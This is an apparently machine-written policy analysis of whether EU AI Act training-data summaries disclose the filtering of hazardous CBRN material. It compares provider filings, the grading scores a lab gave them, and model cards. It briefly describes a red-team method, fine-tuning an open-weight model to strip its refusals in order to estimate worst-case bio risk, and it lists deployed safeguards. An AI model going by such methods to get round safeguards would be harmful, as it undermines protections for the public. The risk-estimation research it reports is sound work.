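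The copy of the textbook is illegal only because of how it was made. The copyright exception for text and data mining covers only works that the provider can lawfully access, which rules out a pirated copy. If the provider replaced it with a licensed copy, the model would learn the same facts about poisons. Even a truthful report that the provider had removed the pirated book would therefore not show whether it filters out toxicology.

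### How much of a hazard filter providers must describe

On a narrow reading of Section 3.2, a provider has to describe only its measures against content that is already illegal. Most dual-use science is lawful, so on this reading a provider need not mention filtering it. The wording supports this reading, and so does the Commission's decision to narrow the January draft's "unwanted content" to illegal content.

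A critic could argue for a broader reading, under which a provider that filters out instructions for chemical and biological weapons should describe the whole filter. The definition of terrorist content includes such instructions, so the filter will remove at least some illegal material. The critic could also cite the European Commission's remark in the Notice about researchers evaluating risks and harms, since hazardous biology is an obvious example.

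The argument from terrorist content is sound, but it does not cover the scientific papers that the same filter removes. The remark on risks and harms is weaker support because no question on the form follows from it. The Commission's concern about models spreading material at scale does not support the critic's case either, because that passage also covers only illegal content.

A filter that removes illegal content by accident is a harder case that falls between the two readings. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from scientific papers, and a similar filter might also remove a terrorist manual that uses the same technical terms. Section 3.2 covers measures "taken to avoid or remove illegal content". A provider could say that it used the filter to remove dangerous science and that removing the manual was a side effect. A critic could answer that the filter does remove illegal content,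 whatever its designers intended. The provider's interpretation fits the wording slightly better, but a cautious provider would mention the filter.

Overall, the texts support the narrow reading, provided that it includes weapons instructions with a terrorist purpose. Even for those instructions, the duty produces little information. Terrorist content includes propaganda and recruitment material as well as manuals, and the template does not require providers to separate them. A company that removes only propaganda videos and one that searches carefully for instructions on biological weapons could both write "we remove terrorist content".

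Neither the European Commission nor any court appears to have ruled on whether dual-use material can fall under Section 3.2. The Commission's FAQ mentions the removal of "illegal content" but does not define the term. The question has had little time to reach a court, because the Commission could not enforce the duty until August 2026.

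## What developers have published

By early December 2026, AI developers had published at least 80 training summaries. In twelve of them, from nine providers, the data-processing section does not mention filtering out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, or give a figure for how much data any filter removed. NVIDIA comes closest to mentioning such filtering, listing weapons content among the content it tries to reduce. Most of the other providers include a sentence or two about illegal content, which is roughly what Section 3.2 requires.

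### How to find a summary

There is no single register of summaries. Each provider publishes its own, in a different format, according to Maynard's *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, a dataset that compares filings from Google, Meta and Microsoft. Maynard found several of the summaries by working backwards from an academic survey and from model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

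The nearest thing to a register of these summaries is *Discovered Public Summaries*, a list kept by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. Two of the Lab's researchers devised the 242-question scoring method with a colleague at Mozilla. For each summary, the list links to the page where the summary was found, an archived copy and, if the summary has been graded, the evaluation. The archived copies are useful because providers revise their summaries.

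Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab had to search hard for the developers' summaries. Their *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that OpenAI keeps its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation. Google, Anthropic and Mistral have dedicated pages, but the researchers say they found these only by chance.

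For a model that is not on the list, a reader can copy the search routine in AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*:

1. Search the web for "public summary of training content" or "Article 53(1)(d) public summary" with the name of the model.
2. Look at the page where the developer shares the model's weights or its model card.
3. Look through the legal and compliance pages on the developer's website.
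4. Check the technical report.

Another useful search term is "data summary". Microsoft used that title for Phi-4, in a file called "data_summary_card.md", and Hugging Face used it for SmolLM3.

A file's title can mislead readers about which models it covers, so the contents are worth checking. *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), from SpacexAI (formerly xAI), is the summary for Grok 4.6, a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5. NVIDIA put two summaries into one PDF, and the one that mentions weapons is easy to miss because it comes second, after a long appendix of image and video datasets.

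### How many summaries exist

In late 2025, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that major providers were releasing new models in the EU without a proper summary, although they had signed the Code of Practice. Blankvoort and colleagues searched exhaustively and had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, more than five months after the duty began.

The threat of fines seems to have helped get summaries published. On 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries and thought 20 more were missing. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* reported 80 summaries and 46 models without one.

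Some of the new summaries were for models that had been on the market for months. GPT-5.2 reached the EU market on 11 December 2025, but the first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and dated the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) 2 July 2026. Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) for Ministral 3 8B is dated 31 July 2025, but Mistral states in it that the model went on the market on 2 December 2025, so the year in the summary's date should probably be 2026.

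Chinese developers also began to file. In August the Lab could find a summary from only one of them, MiniMax. The December list also includes Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek.

The count of 46 missing summaries is less certain than the count of 80 found. The Lab calls the 46 preliminary, and it depends on judgements about which models need their own summary. Google accounts for 14 of the 46. One of those appears to be Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google names in its summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family, so the Lab and Google may disagree about whether a family can share a summary.

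OpenAI has filed a summary for the Luna version of GPT-5.6 but not for the Sol version. The AI Accountability Lab accepts that OpenAI might not need a second summary if it built Sol from Luna, but the lab intends to treat such models as separate in future.

The list could also be too short. In August the Lab named Alibaba and Moonshot among the Chinese companies that had recently released notable models, but in December it listed neither company's summary as found or missing.

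### How the Lab grades them

The Lab gives each summary two scores. The transparency score measures how far the provider has supplied the required information, and it covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness score measures whether people can act on that information, and it covers accessibility and comprehension.

A grader answers each applicable question with 1 (sufficient), 0.5 (partly sufficient) or 0 (insufficient), and multiplies the answer by a weight between 1 and 25. The score is the total as a percentage of the most points the summary could have earned. Questions that don't apply drop out of the calculation. The AI Accountability Lab then converts the percentage into a grade:

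| Grade | Lowest score | The Lab's label |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | 95 | Excellent |
| A | 90 | Highly satisfactory |
| B+ | 80 | Satisfactory |
| B | 75 | Acceptable |
| C+ | 60 | Adequate |
| C | 50 | Marginal |
| D+ | 40 | Inadequate |
| D | 25 | Unsatisfactory |
| F | 0 | Unacceptable |

The researchers weighted each piece of information by how important they thought it was, and they acknowledge that this is subjective. One of the three, Maximilian Gahntz of Mozilla, had co-written the fuller template that civil-society groups proposed in 2024, so a provider might think the grading strict. Anyone who disagrees with the weights can recalculate the scores, because the researchers publish every question and its weight.

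The Lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries by early December. It had not yet graded the other 16, including the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 64, 46 received a C+ or a C for transparency. Grades for usefulness were lower, with 27 summaries receiving a D+ or below.

The best grades went mostly to small developers and open projects. Pleias, a French company, received an A+ on both scores for its Baguettotron and Monad models. The Swiss project Apertus and the French project OpenLLM France also did well, and SmolLM3 received a B+ on both. The largest American companies generally received lower grades. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received a D+ for usefulness, while Google's two received a C. DeepSeek-V4 received a D+ on both scores.

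The two scores can also differ. Kolibri-1, from the German company Aleph Alpha, has an A+ for transparency but a C+ for usefulness. Adobe Firefly has a C+ for transparency and a B+ for usefulness.

Microsoft's Phi-4 came last, with a D for transparency and an F for usefulness, though these grades are slightly unfair. According to AI Accountability Lab's *Phi-4*, the researchers found no document that Microsoft had explicitly published as the model's summary, so they graded the "data summary" file because its structure closely matched the template. That file gives the model's release date as 12 December 2024 (Microsoft, 2025), which makes Phi-4 one of the older models whose summaries are not due until August 2027. Microsoft may yet replace the file with a fuller one.

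### What twelve providers' forms contain on filtering

The comparison below covers twelve filings from nine providers, counting the two versions of xAI's filing separately. It excludes most of the 80 summaries, including those for SmolLM3 and DeepSeek-V4, so its results may not apply to them.

#### Methods without a target

Developers most commonly answer Section 3.2 by listing methods without saying what the methods are meant to catch, beyond "illegal content". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) answers it in a single sentence, which mentions protective measures "such as active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" but does not specify what the company scores or blocks.

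Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the model Muse Spark, has two sentences in this field. Meta lists "cleaning, filtering, summarization and ratings" and adds that it takes "proactive measures" to keep illegal content out. Cleaning and summarising are ordinary ways to prepare data, and the European Commission excludes data selection from this field, so the first sentence may fall outside its scope.

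OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is more specific about methods but doesn't make clear which ones were used for this model. OpenAI writes that its measures "may include" automated filtering, keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each file with those of known illegal files. The AI Accountability Lab criticised the same kind of wording in Microsoft's summaries because readers can't tell whether the company took the action described.

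The answer for GPT-5.2 is identical. OpenAI released the two models almost nine months apart and changed other parts of the form. For example, the web-crawling period ran from about 2018 to August 2025 for the older model and from about March 2013 to May 2026 for the newer one. The answer to Section 3.2 would be accurate whether OpenAI kept the same filters or replaced all of them.

xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) has a shorter list: "filtering, keyword-based rules and model-based classifiers". Unlike OpenAI, xAI states outright that its measures include these. But keywords and model-based classifiers are two of the three examples that the European Commission gives in the template, so naming them tells a reader little about xAI's own system.

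In its post of 7 August, the Lab pointed out that xAI had not mentioned removing child sexual abuse material. Five days later, the company published a second version of the form. It expanded several other answers, but in Section 3.2 it changed only its own name, from xAI to SpacexAI.

Mistral says it uses public datasets whose compilers already apply "industry-recognized mechanisms" to exclude "illegal and harmful content". It then applies its own "proprietary filters, deduplication, and safety classifiers" to remove "any residual illegal content". Mistral uses the word "harmful", which could cover lawful but dangerous material, only when describing the compilers' filtering, not its own.

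Mistral also says that Ministral 3 8B depends on an earlier model, Mistral Small 3.1. Mistral released that model in March 2025, so its summary is not yet due. Any knowledge that Ministral 3 8B inherited from the earlier model would not have gone through the newer filters.

#### Providers that name kinds of content

Unlike the companies above, Google names some of the content it filters. It says its process "may involve" removing harmful content, including material that is pornographic, violent or in breach of laws on child sexual abuse material. Pornographic and violent material is often lawful, so Google has described more than Section 3.2 requires. It might also count weapons instructions as "harmful", but its examples suggest it means offensive material rather than technical knowledge.

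Google gives this answer in a single form that covers at least eight models, from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google says the later models are based on Gemini 3 Pro and refers readers to each one's model card for details. Readers could not tell from the shared form whether the filtering changed between models.

NVIDIA's summary for the Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models has the longest list of content that its safeguards target. It describes "layered automated and human safeguards" against content that is illegal, harmful or against NVIDIA's policies. The list includes child sexual abuse material, hate speech, profanity and "weapons and criminal-planning content". None of the other eleven summaries has a comparable reference to weapons in Section 3.

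NVIDIA also used a guard model, an AI model trained to recognise unsafe content, and says it fine-tuned this model on the Nemotron Content Safety Dataset v2. Researchers can look for the dataset to see what sort of material the model learned to flag. NVIDIA used the same model to check its synthetic data. Filtering web pages does not catch dangerous text that another AI model writes later.

Even so, this does not amount to a claim that NVIDIA filtered hazardous data. "Weapons" could mean firearms, and its place beside criminal planning suggests that NVIDIA meant text about committing crimes. NVIDIA does not mention chemical or biological weapons or explain how it treats dual-use science. This matters because NVIDIA lists biomedical text, academic papers and patents among these models' training data. It describes its safeguards as "designed to reduce the presence of" the unwanted content and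 gives no amounts or error rates.

NVIDIA does not mention weapons in its other summary, for Nemotron Nano v2 12B VL. It describes scanning for child sexual abuse images, screening for explicit pictures and profane text, and filtering with rules and models. Several sentences from this description reappear in the Nemotron 3 summary, after the weapons passage. The weapons filter may have been new, or NVIDIA may only have described more of what it was already doing.

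#### A fully described filter for something else

The Swiss National AI Institute's summary for Apertus v1.5 gives the best technical description of a filter. The institute removed "toxic documents" with a classifier built on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, and it links to the public dataset it trained the classifier on. It also says that it makes its additional quality classifiers available. An outsider could examine these tools, which is impossible when a summary mentions only "scoring" or "proprietary filters".

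But toxic text usually means abuse, hate or obscenity. A neutrally worded protocol for growing a virus contains none of these, so a toxicity classifier would probably let it through. The Swiss answer is therefore a good example of how to describe a filter, but it isn't evidence that the developer filtered hazardous data.

Apertus v1.5 is also the only one of the twelve with anything in Section 3.3, the optional box. The institute uses it to explain the "Goldfish loss", a technique meant to protect copyright by stopping the model from memorising long passages word for word. The training loss leaves out about one token in every fifty, so the model cannot reliably reproduce a passage longer than about fifty tokens. Unlike the token filter that Rathi and Radford tested, this technique skips tokens regardless of their subject, and the model still learns what the text is about.

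The other providers left Section 3.3 blank or marked it as not applicable, except for Microsoft, whose form for Phi-4 has neither this box nor a field on illegal content. Microsoft's only disclosure about filtering in that section is its answer of "Yes" when asked whether it cleaned or modified the dataset before training. On its website, Microsoft says more generally that it filters crawled web data for safety and removes illegal content.

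#### The results side by side

The table shows what each provider discloses in Section 3. "General" means the provider refers to illegal content without naming a specific kind.

| Model | Illegal content named | Method named | Hazardous or CBRN data named | Amount removed given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra | General | Filters, keywords, hash-matching and classifiers, which OpenAI "may" use | No | No |
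| Claude Opus 5 | General | Filtering, scoring, moderation, blocking | No | No |
| Gemini 3 Pro family | Child sexual abuse material | "Safety filtering" | No | No |
| Grok 4.5 (both versions) | General | Filters, keywords, classifiers | No | No |
| Muse Spark | General | Cleaning, filtering, summarisation, ratings | No | No |
| Ministral 3 8B | General | Blocklists, proprietary filters, classifiers | No | No |
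| Nemotron Nano v2 12B VL | Child sexual abuse material | Image scans, rules, models | No | No |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Several kinds, including child sexual abuse material | Guard model, image scans, rules, human checks | "Weapons" only; no CBRN | No |
| Apertus v1.5 | None; "toxic documents" instead | Named classifier with public training data | No | No |
| Phi-4 | None | None | No | No |

In this section of the form, no provider reports a threshold, an error rate or a test of the model with and without the filter. Most providers' forms therefore give at most one of the six facts a reader needs to check a claim: the method, described only in outline.

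### "Filtered for quality and safety"

Some providers also mention filtering in fields where the template does not ask about it. OpenAI writes in Section 1.3 that the text it used to train GPT-6 Astra was "curated and filtered for quality and safety". It says much the same about images, audio and video, and again when it describes the web pages it crawled. xAI uses almost the same phrase for text, images, audio and video.

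The two companies' use of the word "safety" is compatible with CBRN filtering but doesn't confirm it, because neither company defines the word. It could cover pornography, self-harm, malicious code or instructions for nerve agents. Both companies apply it to audio and video as well as text, so they probably mean something broad.

The wording also looks like boilerplate. In the August version of its form, SpacexAI added that some of its public datasets go through "quality filtering, deduplication, and safety filtering before training". OpenAI had used the same words in its summary for GPT-5.2, dated 30 July. The statement may be true of both companies, but a description that one company can borrow from another unchanged gives very little information about how either processes its data.

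Anthropic and Meta do not mention safety filtering in their forms, but that doesn't show that they filter less than OpenAI or xAI. Chen and colleagues ran their filtering experiment at Anthropic, yet the company doesn't mention safety filtering in its summary for Claude Opus 5, though it links to its system cards at the top of the form.

### Clues in the lists of sources

The fields on data sources could have given some indirect evidence, starting with how providers selected from large public datasets (Section 2.1). The Swiss National AI Institute explains its selection properly. It filtered its large datasets for toxicity, quality and website owners' opt-outs, and refers readers to its technical report and public code. OpenAI names Common Crawl and says it takes account of opt-outs and of a US government list of piracy sites. Anthropic and Mistral name Common Crawl without explaining how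 they selected pages from it.

Most of the providers confirm that they trained on the kinds of sources likely to contain dual-use material. OpenAI includes academic, research and patent repositories among its most relevant crawled websites, Google mentions the research sector, and xAI mentions "certain scientific text". The template asks for a list of domains, but they describe types of website instead. In August, the AI Accountability Lab had found no provider that named the specific sites it crawled. NVIDIA, whose Nemotron 3 summary is dated 10 August, names two, github.com and youtube.com. Without the list, a reader can't tell which scientific archives a provider used, let alone what it removed from them.

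The size bands also reveal little about filtering. The Swiss institute ticked the top band for text, more than 10 trillion tokens, and chose to give the actual figure, 17 trillion. It could have removed another 40% of its text, far more than any filter O'Brien and colleagues tested removed, and still ticked the same band. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Mistral also ticked the top band but gave no exact figure.

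### Why a one-sentence answer can score 90%

Anthropic disclosed little about its filters in its summary for Claude Opus 5. It answered Section 3.2 with the single sentence about "filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" and marked Section 3.3 "Not applicable". The Lab's website still gives Claude Opus 5 a score of 90% for transparency in the data-processing section.

AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) breaks the score down by quality, and the published weights make it possible to work out how the sentence did. The Lab asks four questions about Section 3.2, each worth 15 points:

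| Question about the answer | Counts towards | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Does it describe any measures? | Transparency | 7.5 |
| Is it accurate? | Transparency | 15 |
| Is it easy to understand? | Usefulness | 15 |
| Is everything in it pertinent? | Usefulness | 15 |

The sentence earned 52.5 out of 60 points, losing marks only because the graders thought it described the measures incompletely. It received full marks for accuracy, although nobody had inspected Anthropic's filters, because the Lab presumes that an answer is correct unless something in the summary contradicts it.

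Anthropic earned all 45 available points on the questions about copyright opt-outs, the Code of Practice and consistency with other documents, which make up the rest of the transparency score for this section. With the 22.5 transparency points from Section 3.2, its total is 67.5 out of 75, or 90%. The empty Section 3.3 did not lower the score because the Lab left it out of the calculation.

The same section scored much lower for usefulness, at 57%, again for reasons unrelated to hazardous data. All the points Anthropic lost were for how it respects opt-outs, and the Lab remarks that the company gives little detail on keeping up with requests from people exercising their rights. Other sections lowered the overall grades further, to a C for transparency (56%) and a D+ for usefulness (49%), mainly because Anthropic described its data sources only in general terms.

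This result is consistent with the Lab's aim, which was to measure how well a provider had answered the template. The template has no question about hazardous data. If Anthropic had used Section 3.3 to describe a biological-weapons filter in full, with its target, error rates and test results, and had earned every point available there, its transparency score for data processing would have risen from 90.0% to 90.4%. If it had no such filter, the same one-sentence answer would still have scored 90%.

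## Where developers describe hazardous-data filtering instead

The clearest public statements about filtering hazardous data are in model cards and research papers. One sentence there can be more useful than a whole EU summary if it covers the same model, but it often doesn't, because some of the best evidence comes from experimental models that no company sells. Developers must also document their data processing for the AI Office and, under a California law, for the public.

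### OpenAI's filter for gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company filtered the pre-training text for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from its earlier model GPT-4o. None of the twelve summaries compared above is as specific about hazardous data.

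Even so, the claim covers little of the six-part checklist. It gives a rough target and one training stage, pre-training. OpenAI does not explain whether the filters are blocklists or classifiers, how they treat dual-use papers, where the threshold lies or how much text they removed. It also does not mention a hazard filter for its post-training data, which included science problems.

In Fortune (2025), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI called the gpt-oss sentence and a similar one about GPT-4o hints. She said that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are "incredibly secretive" and avoid revealing details of pre-training, both for competitive reasons and because they worry about copyright.

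OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the company also cut several biology-related pre-training datasets by about half. To look for an effect, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that does about as well on general benchmarks but was trained without this cut. They gave o4-mini the same extra training they had used to stop gpt-oss from refusing requests, and expected it to do better than gpt-oss on biology tests. It did not, so they concluded that halving the data had no substantial effect.

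This comparison doesn't test the CBRN filters. The researchers do not say whether o4-mini's data also went through them, and if it did, the same material would be missing from both models' training data. Halving a dataset also differs from removing a subject, since a fact that appears in many documents will usually still appear in the remaining half.

Wallace and colleagues also tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. They removed its refusals, then trained it further on biology tasks with a web browser. The resulting model did worse than OpenAI's o3 on all but one of their own biology tests and fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The researchers had no unfiltered gpt-oss for comparison, so these scores don't show whether the filter made a difference. On most of the tests, at least one open-weight model from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba already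 scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss.

OpenAI still appears not to have published a summary for gpt-oss, although it released the model three days after the duty began. The AI Accountability Lab's preliminary list of missing summaries included gpt-oss on 2 December 2026, sixteen months after the release.

A summary for gpt-oss would be a good test of the template. OpenAI has already said publicly that it filtered hazardous data, so it could hardly call that statement a trade secret. If OpenAI still left the filter out of the summary, it would probably be because it had answered only the questions on the form.

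### Anthropic's experiment

Chen and colleagues describe their filter in much more detail than OpenAI does. They tried several ways to recognise CBRN content before choosing one:

| Classifier | How it flags a document | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | A small language model learns from labelled examples of harmful and harmless text | Low enough to scan all the data |
| Prompted model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet applies written rules about CBRN content | Too high to scan all the data |
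| "Canary" model | A model specialised in harmful text predicts the document much better than an ordinary model does | High |
| fastText | A simple statistical model scores words and word pairs | Far lower than the small language model |
| Name matching | A program measures how densely listed names of hazards appear | Lowest |

The researchers had no labelled documents for testing the classifiers, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. For harmless examples, it answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions. For harmful ones, a version without safeguards answered questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons. The prompted model did best, with an F1 score of 0.96 (a measure that combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1). The fine-tuned model scored 0.94 and used little enough compute to run on the whole dataset.

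Adding name matching to the fine-tuned model did not consistently improve results. The researchers suspect that the prompted model failed as a second check because real pre-training documents differ too much from the invented ones. A developer can therefore measure error rates accurately on test documents and still misjudge the error rates on its own training data.

To measure the effect of the filter, the researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The 33% reduction that they reported compares how far the two models' WMDP scores, 30.8% with the filter and 33.7% without it, were above the 25% expected from guessing:

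(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model lost about 33% of its lead over guessing. Without adjusting for guessing, the score fell by 2.9 percentage points, or about 9%. The adjusted figure is fairer because even a perfect filter could only bring the score down to 25%, the score expected from guessing. That would be a raw reduction of 26%, even though the model would have none of the tested knowledge left.

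The 33% reduction is still a rough estimate. Both scores have a reported margin of 0.4 points either way, and if those are independent standard errors, the reduction is about 33% give or take 6 percentage points. The unfiltered model was also of "medium" size and answered only about a third of the questions correctly, so the result may not hold for a large commercial model.

The chosen filter caused no significant drop in performance on harmless subjects. The researchers tested prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, and the chemistry and biology questions on which an overly strict filter would hurt performance most. Mathematics results were noisier, better at some thresholds and worse at others.

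This covers most of the checklist, though the researchers do not report how much text they removed. They also leave to future work the question of how much of the lost knowledge an attacker could restore by fine-tuning the model or supplying information in the prompt. For a reader of summaries, the biggest limitation is that the researchers do not link the filter to any model Anthropic sells.

### What companies say about the models they sell

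Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says in its training data section that the company used several cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification". Classification could mean a CBRN classifier like the one in the experiment, but it could equally mean sorting pages by quality or language.

Anthropic used the same phrase in the 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, three months before it published the experiment, and again in June 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Because the phrase didn't change, readers can't tell from it whether the company adopted the filter.

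The system card is more informative about safeguards. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. It lists the protections that it applies for this reason:

- classifiers that check conversations in real time
- controls on who can be exempted from those checks
- a bug bounty programme and threat intelligence
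- rapid responses to new jailbreaks
- security against theft of the model's weights

Data filtering is not on the list, nor is it in the summary of current safeguards in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February. For older models with lighter protection, that summary mentions harmlessness training and channels for reporting vulnerabilities.

These lists suggest that Anthropic doesn't rely on filtering to keep the risk acceptable, though it may still filter its data. A company that keeps its weights private might have good reasons for that choice. A narrow filter may remove too little knowledge to matter, as the experiment suggests, and a broad one could make the model worse at ordinary biology and chemistry. Neither filter stops a model from finding the information with a search tool, but a check on the conversation might.

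OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is also brief. Its section on training has one sentence about data filtering, and the only purpose OpenAI gives there is reducing personal information. In the overview, OpenAI says it improved the model's alignment partly by changing "the composition of our pre-training data". So the company adjusts training data for safety reasons, but alignment concerns how a model behaves, and such a change need not remove any knowledge about weapons.

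In late 2025, Open Future made the same complaint about the model cards for GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3, saying they described training data only very briefly.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company manages severe risks under EU and California rules. Its section on safety mitigations mentions monitoring, automated detection and human review, but not data filtering. OpenAI also says there that it builds its CBRN safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, partly because much of the information needed for a nuclear weapon is classified. A "CBRN filter" may therefore not cover all four kinds of hazard equally.

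The word "filters" can be misleading too. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) lists "Filters" among its safeguards against malicious use, but these are classifiers that act when someone asks the finished model about CBRN subjects. The other two safeguards are training the model to refuse and giving it instructions in a system prompt. Elsewhere, the framework mentions "reviews of training data" as a source of information for assessing risks, not as a way to remove data.

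### How to compare a summary with other documents

The first check is whether both documents concern the same model. OpenAI's claim about gpt-oss does not cover GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may well have kept using the filters, since it had already reused them once, but it has also treated data differently from model to model, cutting the biology data for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini.

What the company filtered, and at which stage, also matters. A classifier applied to users' questions does not change the training data, and a pre-training filter may not cover data that the company added later.

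A summary's list of sources can help readers spot gaps in what a developer says about filtering. In its summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says that part of the data comes from "acquired physical texts", presumably books and other printed material that it digitised. The system card's passage on training data doesn't mention these texts separately. If Anthropic ever announced that it had filtered its web data for CBRN material, a reader would know to ask whether it had also filtered the books, which could include toxicology or microbiology textbooks.

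Dates can be useful in the same way. Anthropic gives May 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff in the system card, but says in the summary that it collected some data as late as July. The two statements are compatible, because companies often add examples and feedback after pre-training. But a claim about pre-training alone might not cover the later data.

Most mismatches about filtering are also harmless. A model card can claim CBRN filtering that the summary doesn't mention, and both can be accurate, because the template covers filtering only for illegal content. The reverse also happens. OpenAI writes in the summary for GPT-6 Astra that it filtered the text for "quality and safety", but the training section of the system card, published a day later, doesn't mention safety filtering. The two documents don't contradict each other, but they leave unclear whether OpenAI removed CBRN material.

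A real contradiction would be, for example, a developer claiming to have excluded all virology papers and then naming a virology archive among its main sources. Even then, the archive might contain other material, or the claim might apply to an earlier version. But the reader could ask the developer a precise question, which a vague answer in Section 3.2 usually doesn't allow.

### What the law requires elsewhere

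#### Technical documentation for the AI Office

Article 53(1)(a) of the AI Act requires providers to draw up technical documentation and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Annex XI sets the minimum contents. For training data, a provider must describe where the data came from, how it was selected, the number of data points, the "curation methodologies (e.g. cleaning, filtering, etc.)" and how the provider detects unsuitable data sources.

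Annex XI goes further than the summary because it covers filtering whether or not the removed text was illegal. A provider with a biological-weapons filter would have to include it in an honest account of its curation methods. But Annex XI doesn't mention thresholds, error rates or the share of data removed, so a provider could still try to meet the requirement with a general description.

The public has no right to see this documentation. Annex XII does require providers to give information to companies that build products on their models, subject to protection for trade secrets, and that information also includes curation methods. OpenAI's *EU AI Act* help page offers its customers a form for requesting documentation under the Act. A medical software company could use the form to ask whether OpenAI had removed any biology text from the training data of a model the company planned to use.

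#### Safety reports under the Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice is for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk if a model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations to train. Companies that sign the chapter agree to assess several severe risks, including CBRN, and to keep them at an acceptable level.

The Code's examples of safeguards include filtering and cleaning training data, monitoring what users type, and training the model to refuse. Each company chooses which safeguards to use and describes its choices to the AI Office in a report on each model.

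These model reports could contain the best evidence about a hazard filter, because the company has to explain how its safeguards reduce the risk and what their limitations are. That could include a comparison of models trained with and without the filter. But a company that relies on other safeguards has little reason to discuss its filter there. Companies have to publish a shortened version of the report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive details.

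OpenAI presents its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of the general safety framework that the Code requires. The summary's section on mitigations does not include data filtering, but because the framework is general, this omission does not show what OpenAI has told the AI Office about any particular model.

#### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data since 1 January 2026. It applies to any system, free or paid, that was released since the start of 2022 and that Californians can use. This includes GPT-4o, which the gpt-oss filters came from. The EU summary for GPT-4o isn't due until August 2027.

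Developers must state whether they cleaned, processed or otherwise modified their datasets, and why. The requirement to state a purpose is broader than anything in the EU template. A developer that removed virology papers to make a model less useful for weapons modified its data for a purpose, whether or not the papers were legal. But the law calls for a high-level summary, so a developer could probably write that it processed the data "to improve quality and safety".

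#### The three channels compared

| Fact about the filter | Annex XI documentation | Model report under the Code | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Only indirectly, through measures against unsuitable sources | Yes, if the company uses filtering as a safeguard | Purpose of any cleaning |
| Method | Yes | Yes, on the same condition | Only whether the developer modified the data |
| Training stages covered | Not asked directly | Not asked directly | Not asked |
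| Threshold and error rates | Not asked | Not asked directly, but could support the case for a safeguard | Not asked |
| Amount removed | Not asked; only the number of data points | Not asked directly | Not asked; only the size of the datasets, in general ranges |
| Measured effect on the model | General test results, without a comparison | Evidence about safeguards, possibly including a comparison | Not asked |
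| Who can read it | Authorities, on request | AI Office; sometimes a shortened public version | Everyone |

The two EU channels probably don't cover gpt-oss. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA H100 chips. At the precision commonly used for training, an H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, so the run used at most about 7.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Even at a tenth of the chips' top speed, the run would have used well over the 10<sup>23</sup> operations that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models.

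OpenAI also released the model under an open-source licence. It does not have to prepare the Annex XI documentation or report on the model under the safety chapter unless the Commission decides that the model poses a systemic risk. The summary is then the main EU document in which OpenAI would have to describe the model's training data, but the Lab can't find it.

### What silence in a summary means

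A summary that does not mention hazard filtering is almost no evidence of whether the developer filters, because developers who don't filter have nothing to report and those who do aren't required to report it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 99% of developers who don't filter and 95% of those who do leave filtering out of their summaries. A reader who initially put the chance that a developer filters at 50% would lower it only to 49% after seeing no mention of it. The result will be similar whenever nearly all developers in both groups leave filtering out.

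If a developer's list of CBRN safeguards doesn't mention a filter, that is stronger evidence that it has none, because a company that relied on a filter would have good reason to list it. If only 40% of developers with a filter left it off such a list, the same reader's estimate of the chance that the developer has one would fall from 50% to about 29%. Anthropic's list of protections for Opus 5 is therefore more informative than the empty Section 3.3 in its summary. The list is still better evidence of what Anthropic relies on than of what it removed, since a company might not think a modest filter worth mentioning.

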